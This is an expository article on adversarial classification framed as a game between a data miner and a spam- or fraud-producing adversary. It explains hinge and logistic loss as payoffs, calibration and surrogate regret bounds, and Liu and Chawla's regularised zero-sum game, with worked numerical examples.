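# Regularised Loss as the Data Miner's Payoff in Adversarial Classification: Hinge Loss, Logistic Loss and the Regularisation Term

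## What does it mean to treat a classifier as a player?

A classifier is a rule that assigns inputs to classes, and machine learning builds such rules from examples whose classes are already known. For instance, an email provider labels messages as spam or legitimate, then uses them to fit a filter that predicts the labels of new messages. Most methods for fitting classifiers assume that future inputs will have the same statistical properties as the examples. Adversarial classification is the study of cases in which this assumption fails because someone alters inputs to escape detection.

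Most of the examples come from spam filtering. Early filters often used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and they worked well at first. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe how spammers then learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up telltale ones with stray punctuation. Providers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers found new ones. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, add the example of credit card fraud, where thieves choose the amounts they charge so as not to set off an alarm. Data also drift for ordinary reasons, but here the change depends on the classifier, so a different filter would have led to different spam.

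Game theory deals with decisions of this kind, where the outcome for each party depends on what the other does. Strictly speaking, the player is the person or organisation that chooses the classifier, and the classifier is that player's move. This player is called the data miner here; other authors write "learner" or "defender", and Dalvi and colleagues use "Classifier". The opponent is the adversary, who alters inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong. Brückner and colleagues prefer "data generator" because their second player represents all email senders, including honest ones.

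### What the data miner minimises

A classifier represents each input as a list of numbers x, called its features. In a spam filter, each feature might record whether a certain word occurs. The label y is +1 for spam and -1 otherwise. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and an intercept b, and predicts the sign of this score, w·x + b. The margin of an example is the label times the score, y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

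Dividing the margin by the length of w gives the geometric margin, the signed distance from the example to the decision boundary (the set of points with score zero). The difference matters because doubling w and b doubles every margin but leaves the boundary, the predictions and the geometric margins unchanged.

A loss function turns a margin into a cost. The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, so its total is the number of errors. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, and practitioners minimise a surrogate loss in its place. Two surrogates dominate:

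- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 - margin). It charges for errors in proportion to how bad they are, and it also charges for correct predictions whose margin is below 1.
- The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(-margin)). It falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it.

The logistic loss can also be interpreted in terms of probability, as Brückner (2012) explains in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Games*. If the model gives the true label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(-margin)), the logistic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

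Training adds one more term, a penalty on the size of the weights. For data (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₙ, yₙ) the full objective is

J(w, b) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where ℓ is the chosen loss, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With the hinge loss this is the support vector machine (SVM), and with the logistic loss it is regularised logistic regression. The intercept goes unpenalised. The textbook reason for the penalty, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, summarise it, is that a classifier chosen only for low training error tends to overfit, and a penalty on the norm restricts how complex the classifier can be. Some authors average the losses instead of summing them, or give some examples more weight than others. Such conventions change what a particular value of λ means, but the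 trade-off between loss and penalty remains.

For example, suppose the data have a single feature, x, with positive examples at 2 and -1.5 and a negative example at -1. A classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 predicts the sign of x.

| Input | Label | Margin | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| -1.5 | +1 | -1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.70 |
| -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
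| Total | | | 1 | 2.5 | 2.14 |

With λ = 1, the penalty adds 0.5, so the objective is 3.0 under hinge loss and about 2.64 under logistic loss. Since ‖w‖ = 1, the margins are also the geometric margins. If the data miner doubled the weight to w = 2, the classifier would still make one error, but the total hinge loss would rise to 4 and the penalty to 2.

### The first game: explicit costs and utilities

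A game is defined by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. Dalvi and colleagues, who gave the first systematic treatment of adversarial classification, wrote the payoffs as explicit utilities. Their data miner gains or loses a set amount for each message, depending on its true and predicted classes, and loses a further amount for any feature that is expensive to measure. Their adversary gains an amount for each spam message that gets through and loses an amount for each change made to it. The adversary can change only spam, and leaves a message alone when disguising it would lose more than a successful delivery would gain, as when an advertisement would need so much rewriting that it no longer sold anything.

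They tested the idea on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each message delivered and lost one unit for each word added. The data miner gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message and, in the mildest of three settings, lost 10 for each legitimate message blocked. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add words. A classifier that took the spammer's best plan into account missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the spammer-aware classifier missed 164.

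These gains are large, but the aware classifier faced exactly the opponent it was built for. Each player knew all the other's costs, and the adversary planned against plain naive Bayes without knowing that the data miner would respond. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier work unrealistically gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they studied how an attacker might learn enough about a classifier to attack it.

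Dalvi and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not solved the game. They proved that a stable pair of strategies exists when every possible change to a message costs either one unit or an infinite amount, but left the general case open. The number of available strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, so searching through them is infeasible. When they ran repeated rounds in which spammers could add words, the data miner's utility alternated between two values. Words that spammers borrowed from legitimate mail soon became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then no longer indicated spam. The proposed extensions included one to support vector machines.

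### Regularised loss as the payoff

Utilities of this sort jump when a message crosses the decision boundary and stay flat elsewhere. Later work replaced them with the smoother losses that classifiers already minimise in training. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi's *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* describes part of this work. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis had the data miner minimise the hinge loss against an adversary who could delete a limited number of features. Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) tested on email a game in which both players have cost functions of this general type and their interests need not be exactly opposed. Another game from the same years has the adversary move first and requires knowledge only of the adversary's payoff.

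In the general form given by Brückner and colleagues, the data miner picks w, and the adversary replaces each training input xᵢ with an altered version x′ᵢ but leaves its label unchanged. The data miner's cost is a weighted sum of the losses on the altered inputs, plus a penalty on w. If the examples are weighted equally and the penalty is the squared norm, this cost is the objective J computed on the altered data, up to a constant factor. The data miner's payoff is the negative of this cost. The adversary's cost has the same form, with its own loss on the same predictions plus a penalty for moving the data far from their original values.

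This payoff differs from the earlier utilities in how the data miner responds to an attack. Once the altered data are fixed, the loss terms and the penalty depend only on w and b, so the data miner gets the highest payoff by minimising J on that data set. This is ordinary training, so any program that fits an SVM or a logistic regression computes the data miner's best reply, without information about where the data came from. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, finding the best reply required a special method, because the data miner had to work out, for each message received, which original spam messages the adversary might have turned into it, and add up their probabilities.

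The classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 makes the three-point example easy to calculate, but it is not the data miner's best reply. Under hinge loss, the best intercept for any w ≥ 0 gives a total loss of 2 + w/2, and negative weights do worse. With λ = 1, the best reply is therefore w = 0 and b = 1. This classifier labels every point positive and still makes one error, but it lowers the objective from 3 to 2. If an adversary moved the points, the data miner would solve the same problem again with the new coordinates.

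The penalty is an odd thing to include in a payoff, because large weights do not in themselves cost the provider money. A count of errors or a sum of money would describe what it stands to lose more literally. Brückner and colleagues defend the penalty on the grounds that the altered data are only a training sample changed to resemble the inputs that will arrive after the attack, not those inputs themselves. The data miner cares about the expected loss on future messages, which nobody can calculate because it depends on a distribution the adversary has yet to produce. The regularised loss on altered training data is a stand-in for that expected loss, and how well it works is an empirical question.

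### Opposed interests and the order of moves

In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains exactly what the data miner loses, so the data miner chooses w to minimise its cost under the worst permitted attack. Much early work on robust classifiers took this view. Brückner and colleagues consider it too pessimistic for many applications, since a fraudster's goal of profiting from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. When the players' interests only partly conflict, each player needs its own cost function.

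The central solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Write J for the data miner's cost, K for the adversary's cost and X for the whole altered data set. Then (w*, X*) is a Nash equilibrium if

J(w*, X*) ≤ J(w, X*) for every w, and K(w*, X*) ≤ K(w*, X) for every permitted X.

The first condition means that w* is what ordinary training would produce on the data X*, and the second means that X* is the adversary's best attack on w*. A game may have no such pair, or it may have several. If it has several, two players aiming at different equilibria can both do badly, so much of the theory concerns conditions under which only one equilibrium exists.

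A Nash equilibrium suits players who choose without seeing each other's choice. Brückner gives the example of an email provider that filters outgoing mail and blocks the account of any spammer it detects. The spammer has little chance to study the filter and try again, and so has to guess what it will catch. The thesis also treats each spam campaign as a separate game, arguing that spammers rent networks of hijacked computers by the campaign and want a profit from each one.

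In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. Either player can lead. Brückner treats the data miner as the leader when a security company releases a filter at regular intervals and spammers can examine it until the next release. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi make the adversary the leader. The adversary commits to a way of transforming its attacks, and the data miner observes the transformation and refits the classifier. An earlier paper by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describes the contest as a game in which the data miner keeps updating the classifier as new threats appear.

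The order of moves decides whether ordinary training is enough. A data miner who moves second can simply retrain, and Kantarcioglu and Xi build their method on this. They generate attack data under a candidate transformation, retrain the classifier on them, estimate how much the adversary would still earn, and repeat this to search for the transformation that earns the most. A data miner who moves first cannot do the same, because each choice of w leads to a different attack, and the regularised loss of w has to be calculated on the data which that attack produces. One minimisation problem is therefore nested inside another, and Brückner notes that such problems are computationally intractable in general.

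Neither order of play fits every case. Brückner and colleagues point out that email providers and card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences, so it is usually pessimistic to assume that an adversary sees the whole classifier before moving. But Zhou and colleagues observe that spammers can send test messages through a filter and infer roughly where its boundary lies.

### How far the adversary can move an input

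An adversary who could change inputs without limit would defeat any classifier that uses them. Some games penalise the adversary for each change, as above, while others set a hard limit on the size of the change, measured by a norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to each feature, and the l-infinity norm is the largest of those absolute changes. A limit on the l-infinity norm lets the adversary shift every feature a little, whereas under a limit on the l1 norm, changing one feature leaves less room to change the others.

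An attack that perturbs an input by d changes its score by w·d. The dual norm of w is the largest score change that an attack of norm 1 can cause. In the two standard cases, the l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm (El Ghaoui, *Hyper-Textbook*). Suppose w = (3, -4). An attack of l2 norm 1 moves the score most when it points along w, and the change is then 5, the l2 norm of w. An attack of l-infinity norm 1 can change both features by a full unit, so d = (1, -1) moves the score by 3 + 4 = 7, the l1 norm of w.

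The perturbation radius ε is the greatest distance the adversary may move each input. An attack within that radius can lower a margin by at most ε times the dual norm of w. With one feature, all these norms reduce to the absolute value, so in the three-point example, where w = 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the adversary lower each margin by up to 0.5. This can't turn either correct prediction into an error, because the positive example at 2 would have to move by 2 to reach the boundary, and the negative example at -1 would have to move by 1.

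A shared budget c limits the total distance the adversary can move the inputs. Xu and colleagues favour a shared limit because separate limits allow the worst disturbance to strike many inputs at once, which makes classifiers overly cautious. In the example, a radius of 0.5 for each of the three points lets the adversary move them by 1.5 in total. With a shared budget of 0.5, it can move one point by 0.5, or two by 0.25 each.

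## Why minimise hinge or logistic loss instead of errors?

People trained classifiers by minimising hinge and logistic loss long before anyone used these losses as payoffs in a game. The reasons for minimising them instead of errors come from ordinary classification, which has no adversary.

### Why counting errors is hard

In the three-point example, with the weight fixed at w = 1, the number of errors depends only on the intercept b. The classifier makes two errors when b is below -2, one when b is between -2 and 1, two again between 1 and 1.5, and one above 1.5. This count is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that gradient descent methods therefore cannot minimise it. The count also has two low stretches separated by a higher one, and in larger problems a search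 can get stuck in a stretch that is not the lowest. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) note in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* that minimising the 0-1 loss can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

Hinge and logistic loss avoid both difficulties because they are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The margin of a linear classifier is linear in w and b, so the total loss is convex in w and b, and adding the penalty preserves this. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe emphasise in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that efficient algorithms exist for such problems. In the example with w = 1, the total hinge loss falls as b increases to 0, stays at 2.5 until b = 2.5, and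 then rises. The total logistic loss has a single minimum near b = 1.32.

But the minimum of the loss, though easy to find, may not give the fewest errors. Moving b from 0 to 1.32 lowers the total logistic loss from 2.14 to 1.69 but raises the number of errors from one to two. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so its total is an upper bound on the number of errors, and the same is true of the logistic loss divided by ln 2. These bounds can be far above the true count, so they don't guarantee that minimising the loss minimises the errors.

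### The calibration theorem

The standard justification looks at one input at a time. The same input can have either label, as when two people disagree about whether a newsletter is spam. Let p be the probability that a given input has the label +1. The lowest achievable error rate, known as the Bayes error, comes from predicting the likelier class at every input. If a classifier assigns the score s to this input, its expected loss there is

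C(s) = pℓ(s) + (1 - p)ℓ(-s).

A surrogate is calibrated if, whenever p differs from 1/2, the lowest expected loss among scores of the wrong sign (counting zero as wrong) is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. Any score whose expected loss is close enough to the minimum then has the right sign.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The proof that this condition is sufficient starts from the slope of C at zero, which is (2p - 1)ℓ′(0). If the label +1 is more likely, 2p - 1 is positive and C slopes downwards at zero, so some positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because C is convex, every negative score then has a higher expected loss than a score of zero. The same argument applies with the signs reversed when -1 is more likely. The hinge loss has its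 kink at margin 1, so it is differentiable at zero, with slope -1. The logistic loss has slope -1/2 at zero, so both losses are calibrated.

A convex, decreasing loss can fail to identify the likelier class if it has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(-2m) for margins m up to zero and exp(-m) above it, so its slope jumps from -2 to -1 at zero. If the positive class has probability p = 0.4, the expected loss is smallest at a score of exactly zero, which does not pick out a class even though the negative class is likelier.

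If a surrogate loss is calibrated, then for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose expected surrogate loss approaches the minimum also has an error rate that approaches the Bayes error. This result assumes that the inputs are unaltered. If an adversary can move them, no convex loss keeps this guarantee for every distribution.

### The best score under each loss

Hinge and logistic loss reach the right sign by different routes. For scores between -1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

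p(1 - s) + (1 - p)(1 + s) = 1 - (2p - 1)s.

This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end: s = 1 if p is above 1/2, and s = -1 if it is below. Scores beyond these limits never reduce the expected loss. The best score is therefore the sign of the more likely class, and it is the same whether an input is spam 51% or 99% of the time.

For the logistic loss, setting the derivative of C to zero gives

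p/(1 + exp(s)) = (1 - p)/(1 + exp(-s)), and hence s = ln(p/(1 - p)).

The score that minimises expected logistic loss is the log-odds of the positive class. If p is the probability of that class, the score is 0.04 when p = 0.51, 0.85 when p = 0.7 and 4.6 when p = 0.99, so it also depends on how certain the label is.

### From surrogate loss to error rate

Calibration alone does not establish how close the surrogate loss must be to its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues answer this by bounding the excess error in terms of the excess surrogate loss. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the Bayes error. The excess surrogate loss is the amount by which its surrogate loss exceeds the minimum.

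Suppose that p is above 1/2 but the classifier predicts -1. Its error rate at this input is p when it could have been 1 - p, so the excess error is 2p - 1. Among the scores that lead to this mistake, a score of zero or just below has the lowest expected surrogate loss. The table compares the excess error with the excess loss of that score.

| p | Excess error | Excess hinge loss | Excess logistic loss |
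|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.368 |

The excess hinge loss equals the excess error in every row. The excess logistic loss is roughly half the square of the excess error when p is near 1/2, and never less than that. Averaging over all inputs gives the general bounds:

- For hinge loss, excess error ≤ excess hinge loss.
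- For logistic loss, excess error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

If the excess surrogate loss is 0.01, the hinge bound guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the Bayes error, whereas the logistic bound guarantees only 14 points. These are worst cases, and Bartlett and colleagues show that their bounds are essentially exact for some distributions. The logistic bound is weak because, when an input is almost equally likely to belong to either class, a wrong prediction adds very little to the logistic loss.

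The guarantee improves when fewer inputs are close calls, with p near 1/2. Under Massart's noise condition, p stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at almost every input, and Zhong (2025) shows in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that the bound for logistic loss is then linear. For example, if p is always at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, the excess error is at most 0.4/0.082, or about 4.9, times the excess logistic loss. If the Bayes error is zero, Frank's version of the bound gives a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4. Bartlett and colleagues consider it reasonable in many practical problems to assume that most inputs are not close calls.

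### The price of smoothness

The difference between the two bounds holds more generally. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, proved that every consistent surrogate that is convex and piecewise linear, like the hinge loss, has a linear bound. They also proved that a smooth surrogate can do no better than a square-root bound if it is strongly convex near the decision boundary, meaning that its expected loss curves upwards there at least as fast as some parabola. Their proof follows the pattern in the table. When the score stays at the boundary and p approaches 1/2, the excess error shrinks in proportion to the distance from 1/2, while the excess surrogate loss shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, added a matching upper bound, so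 the rate is exactly a square root for convex, twice continuously differentiable losses with non-zero slope and positive curvature at zero.

This does not make hinge loss better overall, because smooth losses are easier to minimise and often easier to estimate from data. Frongillo and Waggoner observe that with n training examples, the excess loss typically shrinks like 1/√n for a piecewise-linear surrogate but can shrink like 1/n for a smooth one. The error guarantee for a smooth loss depends on the square root of its excess loss, so it also shrinks like 1/√n, and the two guarantees are about the same. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the hinge loss would be within 0.01 of its minimum and the smooth loss within 0.0001, but both would guarantee an excess error of about 0.01.

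Mahdavi and colleagues studied the trade-off with a family of smoothed hinge losses, (1/γ) ln(1 + exp(γ(1 - m))), where m is the margin. At γ = 1 this is the logistic loss shifted one unit to the right, and as γ grows it approaches the hinge loss. The slope never exceeds 1 in size, but the curvature can be as large as γ/4. A small γ weakens the link between surrogate loss and errors, while a large γ slows the optimisation. After k steps of an accelerated gradient method, the bound on the remaining optimisation error is proportional to γ/(k + 2)², so quadrupling γ roughly doubles the steps needed. The bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss also grows with γ. An intermediate γ can beat the 1/√n rate, but only under favourable conditions, such as a best achievable hinge loss close to zero and a sample that is not too large.

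*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs convex losses that are smooth and also have a linear bound, a combination that these results had for years suggested was impossible. With two classes, the paper's variant of the logistic loss is a straight line of slope -1/2 between margins -1 and 1, and continues as a logistic curve on either side. The join is smooth, and the lack of curvature at zero keeps the bound linear, with a factor of 2. The best score is the log-odds moved one unit away from zero, so the data miner can still recover p from it. This is consistent with Frongillo and Waggoner's theorem because the loss is not strongly convex at the boundary.

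### What the slopes imply

The guarantees do not clearly favour hinge or logistic loss, so the choice depends more on how each responds to individual examples. The hinge loss has slope -1 below margin 1 and slope 0 above it. The logistic loss has slope -1/(1 + exp(margin)), which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it.

| Margin | Slope of hinge loss | Slope of logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
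| -3 | -1 | -0.95 |
| -1 | -1 | -0.73 |
| 0 | -1 | -0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | -0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | -0.02 |

The slopes determine which examples influence the classifier. At the minimum of the objective J, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

λw = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where aᵢ is the size of the slope at example i. In an SVM, aᵢ is zero for every example with a margin above 1, so the weights depend only on the remaining examples, which are known as support vectors. At margin exactly 1, where the hinge loss has its kink, aᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1. Deleting an example with a larger margin, or moving it without bringing its margin below 1, leaves the SVM's weights unchanged. In logistic regression every example has a positive aᵢ. One example at margin 4 counts for little, but a thousand of them have a combined coefficient of about 18. An adversary who shifts many confidently classified messages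 slightly will therefore change the data miner's best reply under logistic loss, but may not change it at all under hinge loss.

Both losses limit the influence of outliers. At margin -10 the hinge loss is 11 and the logistic loss is just over 10, whereas AdaBoost's exponential loss, exp(-margin), is about 22,000. The slopes of the hinge and logistic losses never exceed 1 in magnitude, so a single mislabelled example adds at most its own feature vector to the sum that determines w. This protection is only partial, because the feature vector may be large and both losses are unbounded, while the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1.

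Logistic regression also provides probability estimates, p = 1/(1 + exp(-s)), found by inverting the log-odds. These help when some errors are worse than others. Under the mildest utilities in the Ling-Spam test, with a loss of 10 for each legitimate message blocked, the data miner should block a message only if the probability of spam is above 11/13 (a score above ln 5.5, or about 1.7). An SVM's score cannot be converted to a probability this way, because its ideal score is the same for every p above 1/2. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) mention the SVM's "lack of calibration to posterior probabilities". "Calibration" there means that the predicted probabilities are accurate, which is a different property from the one in the theorem. Logistic estimates can still be wrong if the log-odds are not a linear function of the features, and a strong penalty pulls them towards 1/2 by shrinking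 the weights.

When the loss serves as a payoff, its slope is the rate at which the adversary can raise the data miner's loss by lowering a margin. Hinge loss rises by one unit for each unit of margin lost below 1, and doesn't change while the margin stays above 1. Logistic loss rises with every reduction in margin, and rises fastest for examples that the classifier already gets badly wrong. In the three-point example with w = 1 and b = 0, the worst attack of radius 0.5 causes no new errors, but raises the total hinge loss by 1 and the total logistic loss by 0.66.

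Much of that increase comes from the example at margin -1.5, which was already an error. A spammer whose message already gets through gains nothing by making it look more innocent, yet both losses rise as if the data miner were worse off. Convexity makes training tractable but also distorts the payoff, because a convex function that falls as the margin rises towards zero must keep rising as the margin becomes more negative.

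### What changes for linear classifiers

The calibration theorem compares a classifier with the best of all measurable functions, which in practice means any rule for assigning scores. A linear classifier cannot choose its score at each input separately, because changing w or b changes the scores at many inputs. In the three-point example, w is fixed at 1, so moving the intercept b to improve one score worsens another. This is how the logistic loss could be lower at b = 1.32 than at b = 0, although b = 0 makes fewer errors.

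The problem can be severe. Mao and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Long and Servedio, who found cases in which minimising a consistent loss over a restricted class leaves a constant error rate, while minimising an inconsistent one brings the error rate towards zero. Researchers have responded with H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the class of classifiers from which the data miner chooses. These bounds compare a classifier with the best member of H and have the form

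excess error in H + G ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss in H + Gₛ),

where Γ is an increasing function. G and Gₛ are the minimisability gaps of the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. Each gap is the lowest expected loss that any single member of H achieves, minus the expected loss that would result from choosing the best member of H separately at each input. When H contains all measurable functions, both gaps are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier kind.

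The three-point example shows how much the gaps can matter. Let H contain the classifiers with w = 1 and any intercept, and treat the three points as equally likely. The lowest average hinge loss in H is 2.5/3, but some intercept brings the loss to zero at each point alone, so the hinge gap is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Similarly, the lowest error rate in H is 1/3, but each point alone can be classified correctly, so the gap of the 0-1 loss is 1/3. For hinge loss Γ leaves its argument unchanged here, so even perfect minimisation guarantees only that the error rate is within 0.83 - 0.33 = 0.5 of the best in H. Every intercept from 0 to 2.5 minimises the hinge loss, but those between 1 and 1.5 give an error rate of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

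Zhong works out the function Γ for linear classifiers with limits on the size of w and b. If the intercept can be at most B in size, the hinge bound remains linear but divides the surrogate side by the smaller of B and 1. This is because the score at the input x = 0 is the intercept, so if B is below 1 the classifier cannot reach the ideal scores of 1 and -1 there. With B = 0.5, the guarantee is half as strong. For logistic loss, the bound still behaves like a square root near zero, and B matters only at inputs whose log-odds are larger than B.

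Restricting the class therefore preserves the contrast between linear and square-root rates but adds a gap that training cannot remove. Zhong describes this gap as a property of the class and the distribution that nobody can hope to estimate or minimise. Mao and colleagues find that smooth losses all share the square-root rate, so their guarantees differ mainly in the size of the gap. The data miner can still influence the gap by choosing features, since it is small when the class contains nearly ideal scores at every input.

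## What follows if the adversary gains what the data miner loses?

The guarantees for hinge and logistic loss concern a data miner who trains on unaltered inputs. *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (Liu and Chawla, 2010) uses the same losses in a game where an adversary moves the training inputs. The adversary's payoff is the data miner's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

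### Earlier payoffs counted errors

Earlier games in which the adversary moves first based their payoffs on errors. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010), first circulated as a technical report in 2009, the data miner incurs the expected cost of misclassification. The adversary earns a profit from each bad object that passes the classifier, and the profit shrinks as the object moves further from its original form. The motivating example is malware that sends spam from a hijacked computer. Sending fewer messages a day makes the computer harder to detect but also earns less, so at some point a further cut is no longer profitable. The data miner cannot keep lowering the alarm threshold without flagging too many uninfected machines.

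They worked out a case with one feature, whose mean is 5 for good objects and 1 for bad ones. Bad objects make up 35% of the total. Before the adversary changes anything, the best classifier gets only 0.22% of objects wrong. The adversary can multiply the feature of every bad object by a constant T. Each undetected bad object then gives the adversary a gain of max(1 - a × change, 0), so a larger a means that disguise reduces the gain more. At a = 0.2 the adversary's equilibrium gain was already close to zero, and at higher values of a the error rate fell sharply. When a false alarm was penalised ten times as heavily as a miss, both the adversary's gain and the error rate were higher. They proposed using these equilibrium results to choose features, because a feature that separates the classes well at first may be worthless once the adversary has adapted to it.

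With these payoffs, the equilibrium is hard to find. The adversary's profit depends on which objects pass, and this changes whenever the data miner refits the classifier, so there is usually no formula to differentiate. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore estimated the profit from samples, as Kantarcioglu and Xi did, and searched over transformations by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on. The search may need thousands of evaluations, each with a refitted classifier. They thought it too slow even for the one-feature case, where they used a grid of values instead. Liu and Chawla's earlier game, in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009), also combined error-based payoffs with a random search.

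### One objective for both players

A convex loss removes most of this work, because its slope shows the adversary which way to move. In Liu and Chawla's game the adversary chooses a single vector α and adds it to the inputs of the positive class. With spam as the positive class, every spam message changes in the same way. Let L(w, b, α) be the average loss over all n training examples after the shift. Up to the choice of constants, the problem is

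max over α, min over w and b, of F = L(w, b, α) + (λ/2)‖w‖² - (μ/2)‖α‖².

The first penalty is the data miner's usual one. The second is the adversary's own penalty, which grows with the square of the distance moved and represents how much a disguise damages the message. A large μ penalises disguise heavily.

Liu and Chawla solve the problem by alternating between the players:

1. Train the classifier on the original data, with α = 0.
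2. Hold the classifier fixed and find the shift α that maximises F.
3. Hold this shift fixed, add it to the original positive inputs, and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary can no longer increase its payoff.

Step 3 is ordinary training, and step 2 has a simple structure too. Let aᵢ again be the size of the loss's slope at example i, and let A be the sum of aᵢ over the positive examples, divided by n. The derivative of F with respect to α is -Aw - μα, and setting it to zero gives

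α = -(A/μ)w.

The best shift therefore points directly against the weights, and only its length is still unknown (A itself depends on α). The adversary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it changes every feature if no weight is exactly zero. This fits email poorly, because a spammer adds or removes whole words and can't alter a thousand of them by a hundredth each. *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, a later paper by Yin, Wang and colleagues, including Liu and Chawla, describes the ability to change every feature at will as the standard assumption in such games, and examines attacks that change only a few.

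### The experiments

Liu and Chawla first played the game on artificial data, with two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions. The game ended after 8 rounds, and the adversary's payoff rose from 0 to 0.2696. (In the table of these rounds, the second weight in the first row seems to have the wrong sign.) The rising payoff and the halt do not by themselves establish that the final pair is an equilibrium.

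The main test used 15 months of email, described by 20 features. The first 3 months were used for training, and error was measured in each of the remaining 12 for SVM and logistic regression, both as ordinarily trained and at the game's equilibrium. The paper reports that the equilibrium classifiers held up better as the data changed. A Friedman test, which ranks the classifiers within each month and checks whether the ranks differ more than expected by chance, gave p = 0.0044.

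This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers differed, but the Friedman test uses ranks, so it doesn't measure how large the differences were. The twelve months are also consecutive and come from one collection, so they are not independent trials. The spammers who wrote the later messages had never seen either classifier, so the experiment measures resistance to a year of change in spam, much of it aimed at other filters, rather than to an adversary responding to them.

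The third experiment used images of handwritten digits. The features are pixels, so α is a picture that shows where the adversary would add or remove ink. This helps in understanding a classifier, but nobody has an obvious motive to disguise a digit in this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about real attacks.

### Whose gain is the penalty?

Liu and Chawla state that the adversary receives the loss and the data miner receives its negative, without including penalties in either payoff. The objective they solve contains two penalties. When the players move simultaneously, the adversary's penalty does not depend on the data miner's choice of w and b, so it does not change which choice is best. The same is true of the data miner's penalty when the adversary chooses α. The best replies, and therefore the Nash equilibria, are the same whether each player's payoff includes only its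 own penalty or both penalties enter a single zero-sum payoff.

However, Liu and Chawla call their game a Stackelberg game, and an adversary who moves first can foresee the data miner's reply. Each α leads to a different w, with a different penalty. If the adversary maximises F, it counts (λ/2)‖w‖² as its own gain, as though a spammer earned money whenever the provider's filter needed larger weights.

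Two points are enough to show the effect. A positive example is at 1 and a negative one at -1, the data miner uses hinge loss, and λ = 1/4 and μ = 1/2. The adversary moves the positive example a distance s to the left, leaving a gap of 2 - s. If the gap is at least 1, the data miner's best reply is w = 2/(2 - s), which brings the loss to zero. If the gap is between 0 and 1, the best reply is w = 2(2 - s), and the average loss is 1 - (2 - s)².

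| Shift s | Loss after the reply | Data miner's penalty | Adversary's cost | F | Loss minus adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | -0.25 |
| 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

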